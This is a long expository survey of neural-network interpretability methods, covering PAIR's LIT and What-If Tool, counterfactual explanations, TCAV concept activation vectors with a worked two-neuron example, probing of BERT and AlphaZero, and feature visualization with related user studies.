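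To use LIT, a developer wraps a model and a dataset in a small amount of code that declares what they contain, for example that the model takes a text segment and returns class probabilities and embeddings. LIT uses these declarations to open the modules that apply, so a plot of embeddings appears only if the model returns embeddings. The modules are linked, so if the user selects a cluster in the plot, the metrics table shows the accuracy for that cluster alone. The 2020 version could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

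In one case study, Tenney and colleagues asked whether a film review classifier could handle negation. They searched a standard test set for the word "not" and found 56 examples. The model, a version of the language model BERT, classified all of them correctly.

A model could also get that result by treating "not" as a negative sign, regardless of what it negates, if most sentences containing the word are negative. The team picked a negative review: "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Saliency maps marked "not" and "ultimate" as important, which fits either explanation.

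When they then removed "not", the prediction was strongly positive. When they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", so that the film was "not the worst", the prediction was mildly positive. The second edit is more informative because a model that merely added up good and bad words should have given a clearly negative prediction for a sentence with two bad ones.

This is good evidence about one sentence. The team could have applied similar edits to all 56 examples to find out whether the result holds more generally.

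Another of their case studies used a whole dataset to test a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence in the dataset mentions a worker and another person, such as a technician and a customer. For occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns that referred to the worker, but only 37.5% of female ones.

### Internals and behaviour on one screen

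The What-If Tool shows only a model's inputs and outputs, while LIT also shows some of what happens in between. LIT's ten original modules can be sorted as follows.

| What the module shows or does | Modules |
|---|---|
| Internal representations | Embeddings (activations from a chosen layer, in three dimensions); attention (for each layer and head) |
| Attribution to the words of the input | Salience maps |
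| Behaviour only | Predictions, confusion matrix, metrics table, scalar plot |
| Inputs, and changes to them | Data table, datapoint editor, counterfactual generator |

Some methods for making salience maps, such as LIME, need only the model's outputs. Gradient methods also need access to its weights, because they compute how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

PAIR also has its own gradient method, SmoothGrad. Gradient maps of images tend to be speckled because a tiny change to a pixel can change the gradient a lot. SmoothGrad makes several copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. PAIR's *Tools & Platforms* page describes this as removing noise by adding noise. SmoothGrad alters the input to get a steadier attribution, not to test a hypothesis about the model.

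Tenney and colleagues used LIT's access to a model's internals to investigate an error in a news summary. The model had written that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". They used embeddings from the part of the network that generates text to retrieve the 25 most similar passages from the training data. The word "captain" appeared 34 times in these passages, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times. They took this to suggest that the training data had made the model strongly inclined to produce the phrase.

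The guess is reasonable, but a search for passages similar to one about a cricket captain will find passages with the word "captain" whether or not they caused the error. Someone could test the guess by retraining the model without those passages, or by changing the embedding itself and seeing what the model writes. None of LIT's original modules could do the second test. They let users look at activations and change text, and other researchers worked on changing activations.

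### Objections to nearest neighbours and persuasive displays

A person who asks why a bank refused them a loan usually wants to know what to do about it. The nearest counterfactual can be useless for this. In the illustration above, the refused applicant would have to become four years younger. In the census example, the person would have to give up a capital gain of $3,411.

Even a feasible change may not have the expected effect, because features depend on one another. Someone who takes a better-paid job to resemble person A starts again at zero years in that job, which may make the model's prediction less favorable. The tool's edits also don't reveal causes outside the model. Editing capital gains shows that the model's prediction depends on them, but not that they raise a person's income. Wexler and colleagues note that they use "counterfactual" differently from Judea Pearl, who studies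 causation by considering what would have happened if something had been different.

One reply is that the tool was built for people who examine models, and they need to know what the model does whether or not anyone could act on it. Person C is no help to the applicant but is an alarming discovery for the lender's developers, since the classifier would apparently have approved the same application from a younger person. A real data point also has the advantage that its combination of features is known to occur. A value typed into the editor may produce a combination that no real person has, and the model's response to it may not matter in practice.

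These replies work for developers but not for a bank that gives its customers the nearest counterfactual as advice. The bank would need a different search, limited to changes that a customer can make.

A second objection is that people believe what interpretability displays seem to show. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two tools from outside PAIR. One displays a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can read the whole model from its plots. The other, SHAP, is an attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

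The researchers planted common flaws in census income data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that predicted income spiked at 38. Eleven data scientists then explored the data and a model with one of the tools. Only four noticed the problem with age. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues but rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

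In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant in the displays for single predictions.

Some results were encouraging. Users of the additive model read its plots more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and people with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model. Survey participants saw static images and couldn't test anything. Kaur and colleagues recommend interactive tools that let users follow up on what they see, which is what the What-If Tool and LIT are for.

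Interactivity probably would not have helped with the age problem. In the What-If Tool, a histogram of ages might have shown too many people aged 38, and changing someone's age from 37 to 38 would have made the score jump. But a partial dependence plot would have shown the same spike that participants had explained away, and users who thought the spike made sense would have had no reason to investigate it.

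Interactivity can make a tool harder to use. In an early version of the What-If Tool, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the data points. Users found this confusing, so the team replaced the moving points with simpler tables and curves. The team studied the tool with several groups, including four teams and eight individuals at Google and more than 70 people at a Harvard workshop, and improved the design in many ways as a result. Unlike Kaur and colleagues, the team doesn't report planting flaws to see whether users would catch them.

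### The tools in 2026

PAIR no longer maintains some of these tools. In August 2026, its GitHub page listed two of them as public archives, which means people can still copy the code but can't contribute changes.

Facets is a 2017 tool for inspecting training data. According to Google's *Facets* announcement, it has one display that gives an overview of each feature's values and another for exploring individual examples. The What-If Tool incorporates both displays. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Facets as archived, with the last change to its code in May 2023.

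The other is LLM Comparator, whose lead developer, Minsuk Kahng, had earlier built ActiVis. It changes the model instead of the prompt. Two chatbots answer the same prompts, a third language model judges which answer is better and gives its reasons, and the tool groups the results by topic and by reason. In PAIR's demonstration, the judge rated version 1.1 of Google's Gemma model higher than version 1.0, and the tool showed that the newer version used more bulleted lists and never began an answer with "Sure". These results describe only the chatbots' behaviour, since the judge's reasons at most explain its own verdict, not why either chatbot answered as it did. According to PAIR's *LLM Comparator* page, its owner archived the code on 12 February 2026.

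The What-If Tool and LIT were not marked as archived. The L in LIT originally stood for "Language", but it has stood for "Learning" since version 0.5, which PAIR's LIT announcements date to December 2022. The tool now handles images and tables as well as text. Version 1.3, from October 2024, let users debug prompts for large language models, including Gemini and Llama, on Google's cloud service, according to PAIR's *Releases* page.

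## Measuring human concepts inside a network with concept activation vectors

The What-If Tool and LIT let users test changes to an input, such as a different capital gain or a missing "not". Other changes are much harder to make. Someone might ask whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognize zebras, but it is difficult to remove a zebra's stripes from a photograph without changing anything else. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring the effect of such a change inside the network. Both of PAIR's founders co-wrote the paper, as did Wexler, who later led the paper on the What-If Tool.

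In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the user supplies examples of a concept. The method then finds a direction for that concept in one of the network's layers and computes whether moving the activations in that direction would raise or lower the score for a class.

### From a probe to a TCAV score

TCAV starts with a probe, a classifier trained on the network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A more powerful probe might itself compute the property being tested, and its success would then reveal less about the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found that a network's classes became steadily easier for linear probes to separate in deeper layers.

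For stripes and zebras, TCAV works as follows.

1. The user collects images of striped things and a set of random images. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine.

2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations of one layer.

3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary consists of the points where w · a + b = 0, where a is the vector of activations, w the classifier's weights and b a constant. The vector w is normal to the boundary (at right angles to it) and points towards the striped images. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector, v.

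4. For each zebra photograph x, the user computes how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along v. If h is the function that the rest of the network applies to this layer's activations to get the score, this directional derivative is

 S(x) = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(a) · v

5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

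Like an axis in the Embedding Projector, a concept vector can be meaningless. If both sets of images are random, swapping them reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. Meaningless vectors should therefore score 0.5 on average. To rule them out, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that its scores differ significantly from 0.5, after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

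### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, with activations (a₁, a₂). Two striped images produce (7, 3) and (4, 7), and two random images produce (3, 0) and (0, 4). These points are the corners of a square, so the natural boundary runs halfway between the two pairs:

0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 4.9

The left side equals 7.4 for both striped images and 2.4 for both random ones. The concept activation vector is (0.8, 0.6).

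Suppose also that the rest of the network computes the zebra score as

h = a₁ + a₂ − 3 × max(0, a₁ − 5)

Both neurons initially raise the score, but the first neuron lowers it once its activation passes 5. The gradient of h is (1, 1) below that point and (−2, 1) above it.

| Zebra photograph | Activations | Gradient | Derivative along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 6) | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
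| B | (3, 5) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| C | (2, 7) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| D | (7, 4) | (−2, 1) | −1.6 + 0.6 = −1.0 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A derivative of 0.001 would have counted as much as one of 1.4, so the score can be high even if the concept has a tiny effect on every photograph. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for the size of the derivatives.

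If h were a weighted sum, its gradient would be the same for every photograph and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1. At the end of the X-ray classifier, h is a weighted sum of the 1,024 averaged activations, so a concept has the same effect on the cardiomegaly score for every scan.

### Zebras, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network with the car-detecting neuron in *Zoom In*. For zebras, they compared stripes with other textures, such as dots and zigzags. Stripes had the highest score in every layer where the vectors passed the significance test. Dots also scored high in one layer but failed the test. They found that red mattered for fire engines and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, although neither network had been given labels for colour or gender.

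The zebra result is reassuring but weak evidence, because everyone already expected stripes to matter. For a better test, the team needed to know independently which concept a network relied on. They made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were random words. They then tested the networks on images without captions. A network that had relied on the captions should do worse on these images than one that had relied on the pictures.

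By this measure, the networks recognized cabs mainly from the picture, no matter how reliable the captions were. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores for the "picture" and "caption" concepts closely matched both patterns.

The team also showed 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, saliency maps for two of these networks, made with two methods, one of them PAIR's SmoothGrad. Each person rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

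This is good evidence that the saliency maps misled people. It doesn't show that TCAV would have done better, since the participants never saw its scores. Kim and colleagues compared the participants' readings of the maps with their own reading of the TCAV charts.

The final application of TCAV was to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 on photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 scored fairly high, which suggested a possible reason why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less importance at grade 1. Retraining the network to do so and counting the errors again would have tested the explanation, but the paper reports no such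 experiment.

### A user's question and an internal measurement

TCAV belongs partly to explainable AI because the user chooses the concept and the class, needs little knowledge of machine learning, and gets an answer in familiar terms. For example, a doctor can ask about aneurysms without knowing what any neuron does.

The measurement is internal to the network, using a direction in a layer and the gradient of everything the network computes after that layer. To check that a vector matched its concept, the team also borrowed a technique from the researchers who were studying neurons. They generated images that strongly activated the vector, using code from Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. The vector for knitted texture, for example, produced knitted patterns.

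However, TCAV does not reverse-engineer a network. A high score for stripes doesn't show which earlier neurons detect stripes or which later ones use them as evidence for a zebra. The score also describes a whole class, so it doesn't explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a zebra. TCAV connects concepts chosen by a user to a network's internal state, which is useful to both fields but only partly answers their main questions.

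### Grammar and word senses in BERT

Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg soon joined Coenen, Reif and other colleagues in studying the internal directions of BERT, a language model that represents each word by a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), they asked how these vectors could hold both grammar and meaning.

"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" first looked for grammar in BERT's attention. For each pair of words, it listed the attention value from every head in every layer, then trained linear probes on these lists. One probe detected whether two words had a direct grammatical link, such as that between a verb and its subject, with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Another identified which of 30 kinds of link it was with 71.9% accuracy, compared with about 12% for always choosing the most common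 kind. The second probe found 95% of the links between nouns and words like "the", but only 8% of those to adverbial clauses.

Coenen and colleagues also explained why squared distances appear in a puzzling result by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning. A sentence's grammatical links form a tree, and the distance between two words in it is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning had found a linear transformation of BERT's vectors after which the square of the distance between two words' vectors roughly matched the words' distance in the tree.

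Ordinary distances between points cannot match the distances in most trees. If three words are attached to a central word, each is one link from the central word and two links from each of the other two. The central word would therefore have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of attached words, which is possible with two attached words but not with three.

Squared distances avoid the problem. Place the root of the tree anywhere, and reach each new word by taking a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps. Two words separated by m links are then m perpendicular steps apart, and by Pythagoras' theorem

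squared distance = 1² + 1² + … + 1² = m

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a network could approximate this arrangement with random steps. This explains why the pattern takes this form, but it does not show that BERT uses it to predict words.

To study word meaning, the team built a display that plots a word's vectors from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. The word "die" formed separate clusters for three of its meanings, and one cluster was arranged partly by how many people had died. To check whether other words also separated by meaning, the team assigned each word in a standard test the sense whose average vector was nearest. This method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense.

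They then trained a linear transformation to bring out word senses, and found that 128 dimensions did as well as all 768. They suggested that meaning occupies a smaller subspace, separate from grammar. A control makes this less convincing, because a random transformation to 128 dimensions also kept most of the information, reaching 69.6% accuracy against 71.2% for the trained one.

The last experiment changed BERT's input and measured the effect on its internal representations. The team took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The word's vector ended up closer to the wrong sense in 8.23% of cases, compared with 2.43% when the sentences were separate. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. The result shows a specific way that context can distort BERT's representation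 of a word, but the team did not measure whether BERT's predictions also got worse.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

BERT learned from human writing, so it is no surprise that it encodes human grammar. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the program had developed human chess concepts anyway. The co-authors included Pearce, Wattenberg and Kim, who had all worked on the BERT study, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

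AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers studied only the network. They defined each concept as a function that computes a number from a chess position. Many of these functions came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas like king safety, and the researchers wrote 116 more.

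They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and trained a linear probe for each concept. The main part of the network has 20 blocks with 16,384 activations each, so they added a penalty that pushes most of a probe's weights to zero. They scored most of the probes on new positions with

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the concept's average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The team scored probes for every block and at many stages of training, and drew the results as "what–when–where plots". As controls, the plots include probes on the board itself, which show how much a probe can do without the network, and probes on the untrained network, which show how much it can do before the network has learned anything.

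Many concepts were hard to read in both controls but became readable with training, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues report in the study's 2021 preprint that the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation reached an r² above 0.75 in the middle of the network. Other concepts, including several about pawns, were never easy to read.

The team examined the positions where the probe's errors were largest. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead in the middle of an exchange, so its evaluation formula can leave out such captures, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to predict them.

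As a separate check, Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps understood the value of the pieces much better than the one at 16,000, and that the version at 64,000 had improved mainly in king safety. This order agreed with a statistical model that predicted the network's evaluations from human concepts. In that model, the value of pieces became important first and king safety later.

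### Concepts that are readable but unused

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what it encodes, and neither does an LSTMVis display. Stockfish's imbalance term, for example, adjusts for the mix of pieces on each side. Probes could predict its value from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in the model of the network's evaluations. The network might use imbalance to compute something else and then discard it, or it might never use it.

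A probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the concept. Researchers usually deal with such confounders by intervening, but McGrath and colleagues explain why that is hard in chess. If Black's queen is under attack and cannot move without exposing the king to check, for example, researchers cannot change the position to make the queen safe without changing other concepts as well. They could change the activations instead, but this might put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output might then be meaningless.

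TCAV goes further than a probe because its derivative measures an effect on the output. If the rest of the network ignored a direction, the derivative would be zero. But the derivative only describes the effect of a very small step from the current activations, along a direction that may mix several concepts. It doesn't show that stripes helped the network recognize a particular zebra.

Recent work on language models takes much larger steps. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses 500 concept vectors for Google's Gemma 3 model. Each vector is the activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, minus the average for 100 unrelated words. The study adds four times the vector to one layer while the model runs. Such experiments can show that a vector affects behaviour, but a network might respond to a large artificial change along a direction it rarely uses on ordinary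 text.

Concepts can also overlap. Across pairs of the 500 vectors, cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular vectors, 1 for vectors with the same direction) averaged only 0.032, but its standard deviation was 0.281, about 20 times what random directions in a space of that size would produce. Many pairs must therefore be far from perpendicular, so moving along one vector in such a pair also moves along or against the other.

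### The choice of examples and layer

Two users who ask about the same concept can get different vectors if they choose different examples. A vector can also pick up features of its examples other than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues used a vector trained on photographs of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because of the suits CEOs wear.

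*Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vector can also depend strongly on the random examples, and describes this as a potential vulnerability to attack. In the two-neuron example, the striped images average (5.5, 5) and the random ones (1.5, 2). The difference, (4, 3), points in the same direction as the concept vector. If the random images had averaged (4.5, 1), the difference would have been (1, 4). The derivative for photograph D would then be −2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 2, and the TCAV score would rise from 0.75 to 1, even though the network and the striped images are the same.

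The t-test covers only part of this variation. It repeats the procedure with new random images, but these usually come from the same collection, and the concept images stay the same. To check whether a result is robust, a user would have to vary both the collection and the concept images. *α-TCAV* (2026) includes more of this uncertainty in the theory by treating both the concept images and the random images as random samples.

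Other researchers compute the vector differently. *ConEx* (2026) subtracts one group's average from the other's, as the Embedding Projector does, citing evidence that this is more robust to perturbations than training a classifier. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses the same subtraction in language models. A concept may not correspond to a single direction, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes an alternative that learns a region of activation space with a curved boundary.

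The user also chooses which layer to test. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to read throughout a network, while objects became easier to read in later layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which the vectors for one concept in two layers are inconsistent, which helps explain why TCAV can give conflicting results. It also finds that a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. TCAV normally treats a neuron's activation at each position as a separate number, so examples with stripes only on the left can produce a vector for stripes on the left.

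Differences between layers are hard to interpret even when the measurements are sound. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different, grandmaster-level chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could read human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, and concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar declines for some concepts in AlphaZero, but suggested that the network may have used the concept and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

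Concept vectors are still useful to someone who already suspects a specific problem, can collect good examples of it and can check several layers. A 2026 reproducibility study on shortcut learning uses them this way, treating the suspected confounder as the concept. For the COVID-19 classifier, that would mean collecting scans with and without a particular laterality marker and measuring how sensitive the diagnosis is to the marker.

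### Finding concepts that nobody has named

TCAV can test only concepts a user thinks of. If the developers of the COVID-19 classifier had never thought about laterality markers, they would have had no reason to collect examples of them.

Automatic methods find a direction first and look for its meaning afterwards. McGrath and colleagues used one to break AlphaZero's activations down into a smaller number of factors, but could not explain most of the factors in later layers. *ConEx* finds concepts for each class and shows them as saliency maps. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) takes some of its concept vectors from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent activations using a few active units from a much larger set.

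Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that humans don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Kim and McGrath were again among the authors. The team began with positions where AlphaZero's search strongly preferred one line of play to another. For each, they looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible, so that

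v · (activations along the better line) ≥ v · (activations along the worse line)

at every step. In practice, they minimized the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which tends to make most of them zero. The vector then stands for something that the better line has more of, whether or not anyone has a word for it. When AlphaZero chose a line to *avoid* something, they reversed the inequality.

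Most of these vectors were not useful, so the team filtered them in two ways. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fit a vector and checked that it improved on new positions of the same kind. They required that this version rarely agree with AlphaZero before training, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only vectors they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

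Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
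| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it possible to sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop. Schut and colleagues could describe the plan in each puzzle, but found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

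The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because there were only four participants, and they acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they controlled for a similar problem by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. The study had no such control for the grandmasters, so it can't distinguish learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

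## Pictures of what neurons respond to

Kim and colleagues checked their concept vectors with feature visualization, which also works for neurons and unnamed directions. A researcher chooses a neuron, and an optimization procedure produces an image that strongly activates it.

### From noise to a picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the best-known version in *Feature Visualization* (2017). For InceptionV1, it works as follows.

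1. Start with an image of random noise. The network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the image is a list x of 150,528 numbers.

2. Run the image through the network and record the chosen neuron's activation, a(x).

3. Compute the gradient ∇a(x), which gives the rate at which the activation would change with each of those numbers.

4. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

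 new x = x + η∇a(x), where η is the step size.

5. Repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

Gradient ascent changes an image to increase a neuron's activation while the network's weights stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but to change the weights. As a made-up example, a neuron that takes only two pixels as input might have the activation 2p₁ − p₂. Its gradient is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 brightens the first pixel by 0.2, darkens the second by 0.1 and raises the activation by 0.5.

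Without regularization, the procedure usually produces fine-grained static that excites the neuron but that people can't recognize as anything. Researchers therefore regularize it by restricting or penalizing some images. One method maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where R is large for images with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes build up. A third uses a separate model of what photographs look like to keep the result close to them.

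Regularization makes the picture easier to read, but it also adds content that didn't come from the neuron. If a model of photographs fills in a dog's head around a floppy ear, the viewer can't tell whether the neuron responds to the head.

An alternative to optimizing an image is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate the neuron most. These dataset examples show what the neuron responds to in practice, but a photograph contains many things besides the one that activates the neuron. The top photographs for one InceptionV1 neuron suggested that it detected baseballs, while the optimized image showed stripes like a baseball's stitching. However, an optimized image shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, and the neuron may also respond to something quite different. Olah and colleagues recommend using both, because the optimized image shows what causes the neuron to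 activate and the photographs can reveal a second kind of stimulus.

### Turning pictures into an interface

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wanted to do more with these pictures than catalogue neurons. They criticized machine-learning researchers for developing powerful methods, such as feature visualization and attribution, while neglecting the interfaces people would use to explore them. They added that human-computer interaction researchers had started to build rich interfaces but had not engaged deeply with the methods.

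The complaint is a fair description of LSTMVis and ActiVis, which the article cites. Their users could see that a unit was active but had to work out what it responded to from the examples that activated it. Hohman and colleagues, writing as visualization researchers, soon recommended the same combination.

The article's first step is a "semantic dictionary". Each layer of InceptionV1 has a set of channels, which are detectors that run at every position in an image, so each position has one activation per channel. The dictionary pairs each activation with the optimized picture for its channel and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. On a photograph of a Labrador, the top entries might be pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and fur. The pictures don't need labels, which is useful because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the droopiness and length of the ears,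 and the word "ear" wouldn't distinguish them.

A dictionary shows what the network detected but not what effect it had. For that, the article uses a simple form of attribution:

attribution of neuron i = aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation and ∂y/∂aᵢ is the rate at which the output y rises with aᵢ. If a fur detector has an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.1, its attribution is 0.6. A floppy-ear detector with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 has an attribution of 2, although it is less active. The output y can also be a neuron in a later hidden layer, so a user can click on a channel and see which earlier channels contributed to it and which later ones it supports.

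The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same down to zero activation. In the two-neuron zebra example from the explanation of TCAV, the first neuron raises the score until its activation reaches 5 and lowers it after that. For photograph D, its activation is 7 and its gradient is −2, so the formula gives an attribution of −14. But switching the neuron off would reduce the zebra score from 5 to 4, so its real contribution is +1. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge that attribution can fail in this way. They consider attribution reliable between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear, and report that over longer distances it was more consistent for high-level features than for pixels.

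Quantity is also a problem. One of the layers they use has 528 channels at each of 14 × 14 positions, or 103,488 activations for a single photograph. Adding up the attributions at each position loses track of the channels, and adding them up for each channel loses the positions. They instead arrange the activations in a table A, with 196 rows for the positions and 528 columns for the channels, and use non-negative matrix factorization to approximate it as a product:

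A ≈ P × C

With six groups, P has 196 rows and six columns that show where each group is active, and C has six rows and 528 columns that show which channels each group combines. No entry can be negative. The two smaller tables hold 4,344 numbers, and the user sees six pictures with a heatmap for each. One group might cover a dog's ears, for example, and another its fur. Each photograph needs its own set of groups. The groups also depend on whether the factorization is applied to activations, which summarizes what the network detected, or to attributions, which summarizes what caused the current output.

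The article ends with a grammar for describing such interfaces. Each element displays content, such as activations or attributions, in a style, such as optimized pictures or an ordinary chart. The content belongs to a layer that the designer has divided into neurons, channels, positions or groups. Operations such as filtering transform the content. One display in the article is for comparing two possible labels for an image. It shows, as pictures, the channels of one layer that contribute to either label, and adds a heatmap when the user points at a channel. The same terms describe ActiVis, whose content is activations and whose style is shades of colour. Its rows are examples or groups of examples.

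This combines the two fields' methods, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call their interfaces speculative, and the article reports no study of whether people understood a network better after using them. They propose that a trustworthy interface should not lead its users to false conclusions about the model, a principle that can only be tested with users. They note that Jock Mackinlay had stated a similar principle for data visualization.

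### A map of a layer

A semantic dictionary describes only one photograph, so Carter, Armstrong and colleagues built *Activation Atlas* (2019) to give an overview of everything a layer can represent, including what its neurons represent in combination.

1. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and, for each, recorded a layer's activation vector at one randomly chosen position.

2. They projected the million vectors into two dimensions with a method that places similar vectors near each other.

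3. They laid a grid over the result and averaged the vectors in each cell.

4. They used feature visualization to make a picture for each average vector, and attribution to estimate which labels it supported.

The result looks like a map, with regions of fur, faces, buildings, water and so on. As with the averaged rows in ActiVis, a cell can blend vectors that have little in common, so a strange picture might come from the averaging rather than the network.

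The team examined the parts of the atlas showing what the network used to tell great white sharks from grey whales, and noticed that one picture associated with sharks resembled the stitching on a baseball. They predicted that adding a baseball would make the network more likely to classify a whale as a shark. When they pasted one onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark.

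This is the strongest kind of evidence in the article because the prediction could have failed. It resembles DeGrave's marker swap, except that the suspicion came from a picture of the network's internal state. One success doesn't show how often such pictures lead to wrong predictions, though. A group of vision researchers began to measure that with experiments on people.

### Can people predict a neuron from its picture?

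In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) borrowed a design from the study of human perception. Participants saw reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and others that activated it very little. These references were either optimized images or photographs from a dataset. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the channel more.

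People who saw optimized images chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw photographs were right 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident. The result held for experts and lay people, and for channels picked by hand or at random.

This test may have favored reference photographs because the new images were also photographs. The references could help simply by looking similar, even if the participant had no idea which part of them mattered. Optimized images were supposed to isolate what causes a neuron to respond.

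Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues addressed this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that activated a neuron, covered one of two square patches, and asked participants which covering would change the activation more. Someone who knows that a neuron detects dogs' heads should expect it to respond less when the head is hidden. The table gives the average accuracy in both studies.

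| Task | With optimized images | With photographs or other references | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating photograph, several references | 82% | 92% | 50% (chance) |
| The same, one reference | 65% | 73% | 50% (chance) |
| Choose the patch that matters more | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

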